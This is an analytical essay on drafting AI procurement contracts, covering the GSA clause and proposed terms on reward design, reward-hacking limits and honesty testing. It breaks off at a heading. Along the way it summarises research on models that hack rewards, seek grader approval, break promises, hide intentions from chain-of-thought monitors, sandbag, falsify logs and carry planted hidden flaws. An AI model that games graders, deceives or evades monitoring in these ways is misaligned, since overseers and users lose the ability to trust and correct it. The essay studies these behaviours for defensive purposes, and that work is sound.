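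GSA also changed which suppliers the clause covers. Nvidia had argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Under the final text, contractors have to pass the clause on only to subcontractors, defined as suppliers that handle government data. This is a reasonable way to protect data, but it is awkward for a training duty. If an integrator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the company that trained the model may never handle government data. The integrator would then have a duty covering training it did not do, while the developer would have none. The same could be true of a closed model that runs on another company's cloud platform.

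Open models drew separate complaints. PSC (2026), an association of government service contractors, called the obligations on developers of open-weight models unworkable. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir were among the companies with major objections to the June draft. One concern was that the draft might exclude open-source AI. In response, GSA relaxed its rules on foreign control for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, training code and datasets. It did not relax them for models with only public weights. Outsiders could examine much of how a fully open model was trained without the developer's permission, but GSA made this distinction to address foreign control, not to check training.

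Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most references to unbiased AI principles, a requirement she considered technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also preferred the new version, but warned that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the accuracy duty broadly. The final text keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what that meant.

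### A training duty checked through outputs

Suppose an agency asks a chatbot 1,000 factual questions, and the share of correct answers falls from 92% to 84% after an update. The agency knows the answers have got worse, but not why. The developer may have started rewarding confident guesses during training, or the integrator may have changed the search tool or switched to a cheaper model.

The agency can suspend the chatbot immediately, but to win a dispute about the training duty, it would have to show that the contractor's efforts were unreasonable. A lower score is weak evidence of that. A good score is also weak evidence of careful training, because an integrator could add a filter that catches most of a badly trained model's errors. The March and June drafts required contractors to compare the system's outputs regularly with "verified factual sources", but this too would reveal only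 the errors, not how the model learned to make them.

Of the six parts of the test, the consequence is the clearest, since the clause provides for suspension and gives a figure for decommissioning liability. The object is reasonably clear as long as the agency knows which model it is using. The June draft required contractors to disclose every model used in the work, by default within 120 days of starting.

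The condition is much weaker. "Reasonable efforts" has no baseline, so a contractor might argue that it met the duty by including an instruction to be accurate in the model's standing instructions, even if nobody considered accuracy during training. The clause sets no error rate, and its tolerance depends on words such as "reasonable" and "material". The government, as checker, can test the finished system itself, but federal law limits how far it can audit companies that sell commercial products.

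The clause's evidence requirements are its weakest part. A contractor that has to produce only existing documents can comply without recording how anyone chose or tested a grader. The March draft set a minimum period for keeping logs, but it was just 90 days and applied only after a security incident.

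## Clauses on reward design and outcome-based reinforcement learning

A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask for more specific training duties than the one in the federal clause. Four plausible duties are a ban on giving graders the chain of thought, a register of everything that supplied a reward, a cap on outcome-only scoring for long tasks, and a limit on the rate of reward hacking. Each would be a warranty for an existing model and could be a covenant for later versions.

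### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it for writing in its chain of thought that it was about to cheat. After enough training, the model went on cheating but stopped stating its intention to, so its chain of thought no longer provided that evidence.

A drafter who wants to preserve that evidence might write:

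> The Developer warrants that no grader in the Model's reinforcement learning received the Model's chain of thought, or any summary, translation or score that another system produced from it.

Whether a developer has kept reasoning text from graders is a yes-or-no fact. A grader is a program or model with definite inputs, so a single logged episode in which it received reasoning text would prove a breach. Proving that this never happened is harder, but an assessor can read the code that passes text to each grader. Developers have sometimes given graders reasoning text by accident, so a realistic clause might allow it in, say, 0.1% of episodes if the developer reports them. Compliance would then depend on the number of such episodes.

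Without the words about summaries, a grader could receive a one-paragraph summary and deduct points whenever it mentioned a search for the test file. The model would then score higher by reasoning in a way that kept the search out of the summary. The clause can't cover everything that depends on the reasoning, because that would include the model's answer, which often repeats some of it. The phrase "another system" excludes the answer, but it also lets a developer tell the model to summarise its own reasoning at the end of each answer and then grade that summary. Closing this loophole might rule out some honesty training, which has to grade what a model reports about its own work.

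Fine-tuning on filtered reasoning is a bigger gap, because it need not involve any reinforcement learning. The developer has the model make many attempts, discards those with undesirable reasoning, and trains the model to imitate the rest. Let $k(y)$ be 1 if the developer keeps attempt $y$ and 0 if not, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model produces $y$. Imitating the kept attempts pushes the weights in the direction

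$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[k(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

which is also the direction in which the simplest kind of reinforcement learning would push them if $k(y)$ were the reward. So when a model learns from its own filtered attempts, the filter is a grader in all but name.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a related method to plant an aim in a model. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, wanted test models whose aims they already knew. They told gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to act on behalf of graders, and kept only the attempts whose final action suited the grader. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the grader looked like its own goal, and fine-tuned it on the result. The model then favoured what it believed graders wanted on coding tasks outside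 its training. A developer could do this to a commercial model without breaching the draft warranty.

The warranty should therefore also cover any process that selected, discarded or rewrote training examples because of what their reasoning contained. Developers have innocent reasons to filter reasoning, such as garbled text or the wrong language, so the contract would need a short list of exceptions.

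A model can also learn from reasoning that another model wrote. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training sources. If a developer had penalised the reasoning of one of those models, a new model could learn the sanitised style by imitating it, even if no grader received the new model's own chain of thought. A developer can warrant that it did not penalise reasoning in its own earlier models, but for another company's model it can probably promise only that it knows of no such training.

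No drafting can solve the remaining problem. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for the answer changes both. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose a task is worth 1 point, the agent can finish it only by breaking the rule, the penalty is 3 points, and the monitor catches 20% of violations. Breaking the rule then earns 0.4 points on average, while following it earns nothing. Scott and Triantis make the same calculation for a seller tempted to use the cheaper veneer.

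Baum argues, from an analysis of incentives rather than an experiment, that training of this kind favours treating safety rules as obstacles and can favour motivated reasoning even if the reasoning itself is never scored. There is also evidence that the chain of thought omits things that no one has penalised directly. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A developer could keep its promise and still sell a model with misleading reasoning, because the ban removes only one cause, though probably the most direct one.

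### A register of reward sources

Several of these gaps come from not knowing what shaped the model. A register would record it:

> The Developer warrants that Schedule B lists every grader it used to train the Model and every filter that selected training examples by their content. For each one, Schedule B gives the version, inputs, scoring criteria, dates of use and share of episodes or examples.

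Compliance is mostly a matter of counting. The one yes-or-no element is whether the register is complete, and a single missing grader makes it incomplete. Deciding what counts as one grader takes some judgement. A developer may have thousands of coding tasks, each with its own tests, and would reasonably want to list them as a family. But a family as broad as "coding" would make the register useless.

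Shares of episodes can also mislead. In a common training method called group relative policy optimisation, the model makes several attempts at each task, and each score counts only relative to the group's average. If every attempt at a maths problem passes, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the outcome. If a developer runs 900,000 episodes of easy maths, nearly all of which pass, and 100,000 episodes of difficult coding, the register would give coding a 10% share, although almost all the learning came from it. A second column showing the share of episodes in groups with differing scores would fix most of this.

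Even a complete list of graders would miss some of what matters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how reinforcement learning spreads traits that the reward does not target. Let $s$ measure how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the probability of that attempt after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that is visible in the model's output, the change in its average level is

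$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose half of a model's attempts follow a hint from the user. If one training step makes those attempts 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05, and the share that follows the hint rises from 50% to 55%. The rise is the same whether following the hint caused the higher scores or merely accompanied them.

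Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint suggesting an answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The size of the effect may differ in a frontier model, which can do the arithmetic and would have less use for the hint. But the reward was the same in every run, so a register that listed only graders would have identical entries for a model that learned to defer to users and one that did not.

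The variety of training may matter too. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will be rewarded. In a toy model presented in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can likewise make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

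This is awkward for a buyer, because developers also use a variety of training environments to make models generally capable. On present evidence, nobody would want a contract that limited that variety. But a developer could, with modest effort, add the number of distinct environments and any known shortcuts in them to the register, and researchers would need that information to test the prediction.

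### Capping outcome-only scoring on long tasks

If an agent takes 300 actions to repair a program, the final tests might pass because it worked carefully or because it took a shortcut at action 250. A buyer might therefore want to limit scoring based only on outcomes. The best evidence for such a limit is the main experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

The researchers were looking for reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and a second copy on documents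 with the preferences reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of its developer's.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version to cover three coding style issues and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the results of conflicts between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the others.

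Another test involved a higher-stakes conflict. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader was believed to reward completion | Promises broken if the grader was believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

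Before it learned anything from the documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate, so most of the gap comes from its sharp improvement when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That is not very reassuring, because its good behaviour depended on that belief. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of the growth in reward-seeking during o3's training. They compared stages of a single run and had no equivalent run with process-based supervision, so their results are good evidence that reward-seeking grew but much weaker evidence that scoring the steps would have prevented it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions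 from before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 is less capable than o3 and probably had far less reinforcement learning, so both results could be right.

A cap might read:

> For tasks where the median attempt takes more than 100 actions, no more than half of the episodes shall have a reward that depends only on the final result.

Counting outcome-only episodes requires a judgement about what qualifies as scoring the steps. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for passing the final tests and up to 0.05 points for good working habits. Every episode then has a process score, so none is outcome-only and the developer is well within the cap. But an attempt that passes by cheating still earns at least 1 point, while an honest attempt that fails earns at most 0.05. The process score also has no effect if every attempt in a group gets the same marks for working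 habits and the training method compares each attempt with the group average, because the marks cancel out.

The buyer could require the scoring to deduct at least as many points for a serious fault in the process as it awards for a pass. That would make the clause more meaningful, but also more like a design specification, so under *Spearin* the buyer might be responsible if the scoring worked badly. It could well work badly, since a model rewarded for writing tests may learn to write pointless ones.

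The cap can also conflict with the ban on grading the chain of thought. An attempt's steps include reasoning as well as actions, and a grader like Orchard's, which reads the whole record, might well receive both. A contract with both terms should define a step as something the agent does, such as editing a file or running a command.

A developer could also split a job of 300 actions into ten jobs of 30 and grade the result of each, so that none is long enough for the cap to apply. It isn't clear that the buyer should object, since checking the work at ten points is much of the purpose of process-based supervision. The drafter would have to decide in advance whether to allow this, and these experiments give little guidance on that or on where to set the two numbers.

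### Limiting the rate of reward hacking

A buyer could limit how often the scoring goes wrong instead of prescribing how it is done. More direct evidence that such errors matter came in November 2025, when researchers at Anthropic reported on a model they had taught ways of cheating and then trained in real coding environments where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in situations that had little to do with the training.

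Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat. They measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards whatever it believed the grader preferred. After the training, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. The size of the effect evidently varies a lot between models.

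The duty might read:

> In a random sample of episodes from all reinforcement learning runs that produced the Model, no more than 0.5% shall be episodes that the judge in Schedule C, following the instructions there, classifies as reward hacking that earned a reward.

Deciding whether an attempt is reward hacking requires judgement. In the environments where Claude guessed the password "admin123", a developer might call the guess a hack or a reasonable attempt to get past a badly designed login page. If a contract names a particular AI model as the judge and fixes its instructions, the parties can count the episodes it flags. That count may differ considerably from the number of episodes that involved cheating.

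If 0.2% of sampled episodes are rewarded hacks, and the judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it will flag about 0.66% of all episodes. The developer would be in breach, although the true rate is well below the limit and about three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. A sensible contract would therefore have people review the flagged episodes, or set the limit after measuring the judge's error rate on examples with known answers.

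The clause also has to specify whether it counts attempts to cheat or only cheating that earned a reward. Attempts were far more common in Anthropic's coding environments, so a limit of 0.5% would be either impossible or easy to meet depending on which was counted. Rewarded hacks are probably the better measure, because they are what training reinforces. Sampling all the runs also matters, since otherwise a developer could follow a run that had a lot of cheating with a short final run that had little.

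The episodes should come from logs of the actual training rather than from a test arranged later. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Training logs have a different weakness, because the developer may have trained the model against the judge. Baum points out that more training can make an agent better at evading a monitor, in which case a falling rate would be a bad sign. The contract should forbid the developer from using the named judge, or its instructions, as a source of reward. It can't easily forbid the use of a similar judge, but that judge would at least appear in the register.

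The judge will also become outdated. Anthropic's older models missed tricks in training environments that a newer model found, and a judge fixed at signing would similarly miss tricks by the third year of a contract. A new judge's figures would not be comparable with earlier ones, so the developer should probably run both the old and new judges on one version of the model.

Inoculation prompting is the most awkward case. The developer tells the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it does not teach the model to defy its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy for the wider misbehaviour that reward hacking can cause, though the model may still generalise badly. A developer that used it might have a high rate of rewarded shortcuts but a better-behaved model. Depending on the judge's instructions, the clause could penalise that developer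 and favour one that did nothing.

The four hard cases affect the four duties differently.

| | Ban on grading reasoning | Register | Cap on outcome-only scoring | Limit on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on filtered reasoning | Breach only if the ban extends to filters | The filter should be listed | Doesn't apply, since the cap covers only reinforcement learning | Doesn't apply, for the same reason |
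| A grader that receives a summary of the reasoning | Breach | Visible in the list of inputs | May count as scoring the steps | No direct effect |
| Pressure on answers that changes the reasoning | No breach | Not visible | Might reduce the pressure, but this is untested | A judge that relies on the reasoning may miss hacks |
| Training on another model's outputs | Breach only if the ban extends to that model | Visible only if the register covers data sources | Doesn't apply to the other model | Counts only the new model's episodes |

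The last of these cases is the easiest to exploit. A developer could train one model entirely on outcomes, with plenty of cheating, and sell a second model that learned by imitating the first. The second model's training might include no reinforcement learning episodes, so there would be nothing to count toward the cap or the limit on hacking. A buyer who wants either term should extend it to any model that the developer itself trained and then used as a source of examples.

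### The danger of fixing the wrong method

These clauses assume that the buyer knows what to ask for, and there is a serious argument that nobody does. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) states that the field lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments. Brown and Young examined more than 100 sequences of training tasks to try to develop one. Their work is at an early stage and studies reinforcement learning agents in general rather than commercial language models.

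It is also uncertain whether a reward-seeking model is scheming. A model might want high scores for their own sake or to protect some other goal. Only the second motive is close to scheming, and the method that Højmark and colleagues use does not distinguish between them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise, especially if developers use inoculation prompting. A clause aimed at reward-seeking could therefore target the wrong motivation.

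A mistaken clause could do more harm than no clause. A cap on outcome-only scoring could teach models to look diligent. A limit on detected hacking could teach them to avoid detection, if the developer responded by training against a similar judge. A large buyer's mistake would also affect the developer's other customers. Under a ten-year contract, a method that seemed sensible in 2026 could still be compulsory long after researchers had abandoned it.

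Of the four duties, this argument is strongest against the cap, which prescribes a method because of a suspected cause. It is weaker against the limit on hacking, since hardly anyone thinks successful cheating is good for a model, although inoculation prompting shows that the hacking rate can mislead. The ban on grading reasoning depends on the narrower claim that penalising the text can hide misbehaviour, which Baker and colleagues observed. The register barely depends on any theory. If researchers later discover that some training practice makes scheming more likely, a buyer with a register can look up whether its model was trained that way.

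Disclosure should therefore be the permanent part of the contract, and numerical limits the temporary part. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, take a similar view of rules that states might one day enforce through AI chips. They expect that people may come to learn which training techniques are less risky, and they want rules that can change accordingly, to avoid accumulating outdated ones. In their design, a chip could stop working unless it received an update at a set interval, such as every three months. A contract can do something comparable with an expiry date:

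> The limits on outcome-only scoring and reward hacking apply to versions that the Developer releases within 12 months of signature, and then lapse unless both parties renew them. The Developer may depart from a limit sooner if it gives 30 days' notice, describes what will replace the limit and supplies its evidence. Schedule B remains in force for every version.

The expiry date should apply only to promises about later versions. A warranty that no grader received an existing model's chain of thought covers past events, so it should not lapse while the buyer is still using that model.

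Expiry, however, favours whichever party benefits from doing nothing. If the limits lapse by default, a developer that dislikes them can refuse to renew, and if they continue by default, the buyer can insist on a discredited method. Lapsing is probably the safer default, because a bad method would affect other customers who never agreed to it. But the developer could then go back to deciding everything the contract leaves out, so the buyer needs something in exchange, such as the right to end the contract without penalty if the parties cannot agree on new limits.

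The right to depart from a limit by giving notice could also make the limit ineffective, since a developer can nearly always produce some evidence for what it wants to do. The contract could require the evidence to include results from the developer's own training that compare the old and new methods on the same measures. A small developer might find that expensive, but a frontier developer probably runs such comparisons anyway before it changes how it trains a model, so the buyer would only be asking to see the results.

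## Honesty clauses and what output tests can show

Many buyers worry about graders because they fear the model will deceive its users. A contract could instead require the model to be honest, and the buyer could look for lies in its answers without seeing any training records. But a promise of honesty can mean several things, and a buyer can check only some of them by testing the answers.

### Promising a method, an effort or a result

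An honesty clause can specify how the developer trains the model, how hard it tries or how often the model lies. Short versions might read:

> Method: After each task in the Model's reinforcement learning, the Developer asked the Model to report any instruction it had not followed, and rewarded the report only for its accuracy.

> Effort: The Developer spent at least 2% of the computing power for the Model's reinforcement learning on honesty training.

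> Result: The Model lies in no more than 1% of the situations in the Buyer's test set.

A developer could keep any one of these promises and break the other two. It could use the method and get a model that still lies, spend the 2% on something that doesn't work, or meet the limit on lies with a filter that blocks suspicious answers.

An outsider can check only the result clause. Checking the other two requires training records, and the effort clause also requires an accounting rule. If one episode contains both a coding task and a report on it, someone has to decide how much of the computing power to count toward honesty. The method clause, like the cap on outcome-only scoring, assumes the buyer knows which methods work.

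### Rewarding confessions

The method in the first clause is a simplified version of one that OpenAI published in December 2025. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After the model answers a request, the developer asks it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have done, judges whether its answer did each of those things, and mentions any doubts. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession's score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps the points it got by cheating and earns more by admitting it.

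A model can fool the grader, but Barak and colleagues think an honest confession will usually still earn more reward than a dishonest one. They imagine a coding task on which a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating is the better strategy. When the model then writes its confession, a denial might also fool the grader half the time. An admission is easier to check because the model can point to the hack, so it should earn the reward more than half the time.

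They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that weren't that long, and the judge got worse at spotting failed answers as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

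This is some evidence against the worry that an imperfect honesty grader mainly teaches a model to lie skilfully. But it is a favourable case, because a wrong word count is easy to admit and confirm, whereas a hidden goal may leave nothing in the answer for a grader to check.

The follow-up results are encouraging but uneven. In most tests outside the training tasks, a model that had failed an objective by misbehaving was more likely to admit the failure after training. The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had read that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. It often confessed to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the threshold. For a buyer worried about scheming, the motive matters most. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but leave out problems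 that nobody thought to ask about.

Confessions suit a method clause fairly well. The grader needs no answer key, so a developer can add them to all its training environments. Its configuration files would show whether it had done so and whether it kept the two rewards separate. Barak and colleagues also give the effort clause some support, because they believe it may be crucial for spending on alignment to grow in proportion to spending on capabilities. Since confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it, a buyer should also ask for the confessions from its own use of the model.

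### Training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on training OpenAI's o3 and a smaller model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that a user would want. They taught the models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions became much rarer in tests but did not disappear. The researchers could not rule out that part of the drop came from the models getting better at recognising tests.

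In some attempts, o3 wrote in its chain of thought that it was probably being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that removing these remarks raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A buyer can't edit a commercial model's reasoning, so a buyer who ran the test used in the first experiment would have seen only the 13.2% rate.

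A clause could require this kind of training, and a developer's records could show that it took place. But the researchers left open whether the training made the model more honest or only more careful when it detects signs of a test.

### Separating lies from mistakes

A result clause needs a definition of lying that both parties can apply. A model that says something false may just be mistaken, so a test has to establish what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this by questioning the model in two ways. It puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer the fact were different. Separately, it asks about the same fact neutrally, several times, and treats a consistent reply as the model's belief. The paper defines a lie as a statement made under pressure that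 contradicts this belief, and treats a false belief as a mistake.

One of their facts is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest mistake |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie that happens to be true |

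An accuracy test would fail a model for an honest mistake and pass one that meant to lie but happened to say something true. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. The ten leading models they listed in early 2025 lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases.

Scores have improved a great deal since then, but not steadily. By October 2026, the best honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, was 96.28%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A result clause should therefore apply to each new version separately.

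A contract that required only "95% on MASK" would be flawed because Scale Labs counts every response that isn't a lie towards the honesty score, including evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief. These two kinds of response make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total. If a model scores 96% and 30% of its responses are of these kinds, it takes a clear position in the other 70%, and about 6% of those positions are lies. A developer could raise the score by making the model vaguer, so the contract should also limit evasions.

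The score is also less precise than it looks. The leaderboard gives the top result a margin of ±0.41 points, which presumably reflects repeated runs of the same questions. The random choice of 500 situations would by itself give a margin of about ±1.7 points, enough to move a model across a 95% threshold. The automated judge adds further uncertainty. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. As with a judge of reward hacking, errors on that scale could outnumber the real lies if the true rate is around 5%.

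Finally, the buyer may be the one pressuring the model to lie. In 27% of the leaderboard's examples, the model's standing instructions supply the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. In a real deployment, the buyer writes those instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 more often went along with instructions to assert false claims when it judged them fairly harmless. If a retailer tells its chatbot to say that a product is nearly sold out, the developer will understandably object to being penalized for the lie. The clause should state whether lies the buyer requested count.

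### What a clean test result proves

Imagine that a buyer runs 3,000 tests and finds no lies. If the model lies at a rate $p$ in situations of this kind, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

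The buyer can be 95% confident that the rate of lying is below about 0.1%. A bank's chatbot that handles a million similar conversations a month could still produce up to 1,000 lies in that time.

Test results are harder to interpret when the buyer finds a few lies. If the contract sets a limit of 0.1% and treats any lie in 3,000 tests as a breach, a model that lies at half the permitted rate will fail about 78% of the time. If the buyer must instead show with 95% confidence that the rate is above the limit, it needs to find seven lies, and a model that lies at twice the limit will reach seven only about 39% of the time. With 30,000 tests, the buyer would need 40 lies and would catch the same model more than 99% of the time. The contract should therefore specify the number of tests and the number of lies that counts as a breach, not just a percentage.

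The tests must also be independent, and often they aren't. It is cheaper to write 100 scenarios and make 30 versions of each, with different names and details, than to write 3,000 scenarios. If the model treats every version of a scenario alike, the buyer really has 100 tests, and the bound rises to about 3%. For cases in between, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

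where $n$ is the total number of tests, $m$ is the number of versions of each scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for versions of the same scenario. With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.2, 3,000 tests are worth about 440, and the bound is about 0.7%.

No formula can correct for situations the tests leave out. A trading agent might lie only when an auditor asks about a loss it caused. If none of the tests includes such a question, a clean result is no evidence about that behavior, however many tests there are. Drawing the tests at random from real conversations helps, but it can still miss rare situations. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 conversations will be missing from a random sample of 3,000 about 74% of the time.

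### Why behaviour doesn't identify training

Even a perfect measure of honesty wouldn't show whether a developer had kept a promise about method or effort, because different kinds of training can produce the same behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *AuditBench* by planting 14 hidden flaws in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One flaw was to hard-code the answers to tests and present the program as a complete solution. They could produce each of the 14 either by training on conversations in which an assistant behaved that way or by training on invented documents that described a model behaving that way. A customer who caught one of these models hard-coding answers could not have told from that alone which kind of training had caused it.

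Good behaviour has at least as many possible causes. A model might pass an honesty test because its developer rewarded confessions, trained it to imitate a more honest model, trained it on similar tests or added a line to its standing instructions. Suppose that 95% of models with the promised training would pass a certain test, and so would 90% of models without it. A buyer who initially thinks compliance is as likely as not should raise that probability to only 51% after a pass, but lower it to 33% after a failure. These figures are invented, but a pass would be strong evidence only if the two pass rates were much further apart. In Scott and Triantis's terms, the chances of liability after a breach and after compliance are too close together.

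Developers have a related difficulty with their own models. OpenAI tested o3 in a scenario that strongly pushed it to falsify a log of readings above a required limit. At the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts, and its chain of thought discussed graders or oversight from outside the scenario in 54.9%. In the released version, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. A customer who sees only the model's answers has little chance of telling, since OpenAI couldn't do so even with the full chain of thought.

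Outputs sometimes contain traces of training. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When an AI investigator got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples had been full of such users. But techniques like this need unusual kinds of access, and many commercial products allow only ordinary chat.

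### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers have studied how much difference access makes through a series of auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. In an influential 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in a reward model and not to reveal this. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. Four teams are too few to estimate the effect precisely, but the result supports asking for training records rather than relying on tests.

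Sheshadri and colleagues automated the game so they could repeat it many times. They trained their flawed models to resist confessing, then had an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each one and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Investigator's access or target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% |
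| Chat plus the best extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Hardest group of models, average over all tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second AI model to write many openings for the flawed model to continue as plain text. It worked mostly on models that had learned from documents. The best tools that used only the model's outputs did better overall than tools that read its internal activity. For the hard-coding model, one such internal tool picked up features related to programming problems and their input formats. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

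A stronger investigator would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, and flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find than ones that researchers plant through narrow training. The success rates therefore don't transfer to a commercial model. They are also generous by legal standards, since a buyer who made ten accusations against a developer and was right about one would have a weak case in court.

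*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, in which auditors tried to distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from harmless models with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. They could not do so reliably. False accusations were a major problem, and the auditors also missed a sandbagger trained to imitate a weaker model. Probes of the models' internal activity gave better evidence than the models' answers, but the odd habits caused errors in the probes too.

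The auditors did better once they could train the models themselves. Training on a single correct example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Such training would be more useful to a buyer who wants to fix the problem than to one who has to prove a breach. The trainers in this game were trying to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, but most developers presumably are not.

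Together, these games suggest that a buyer with limited bargaining power should ask for information about training before asking for access to the model's weights. The evidence that training data helps is limited but consistent, while the evidence on internal access is mixed.

### Models that recognise tests

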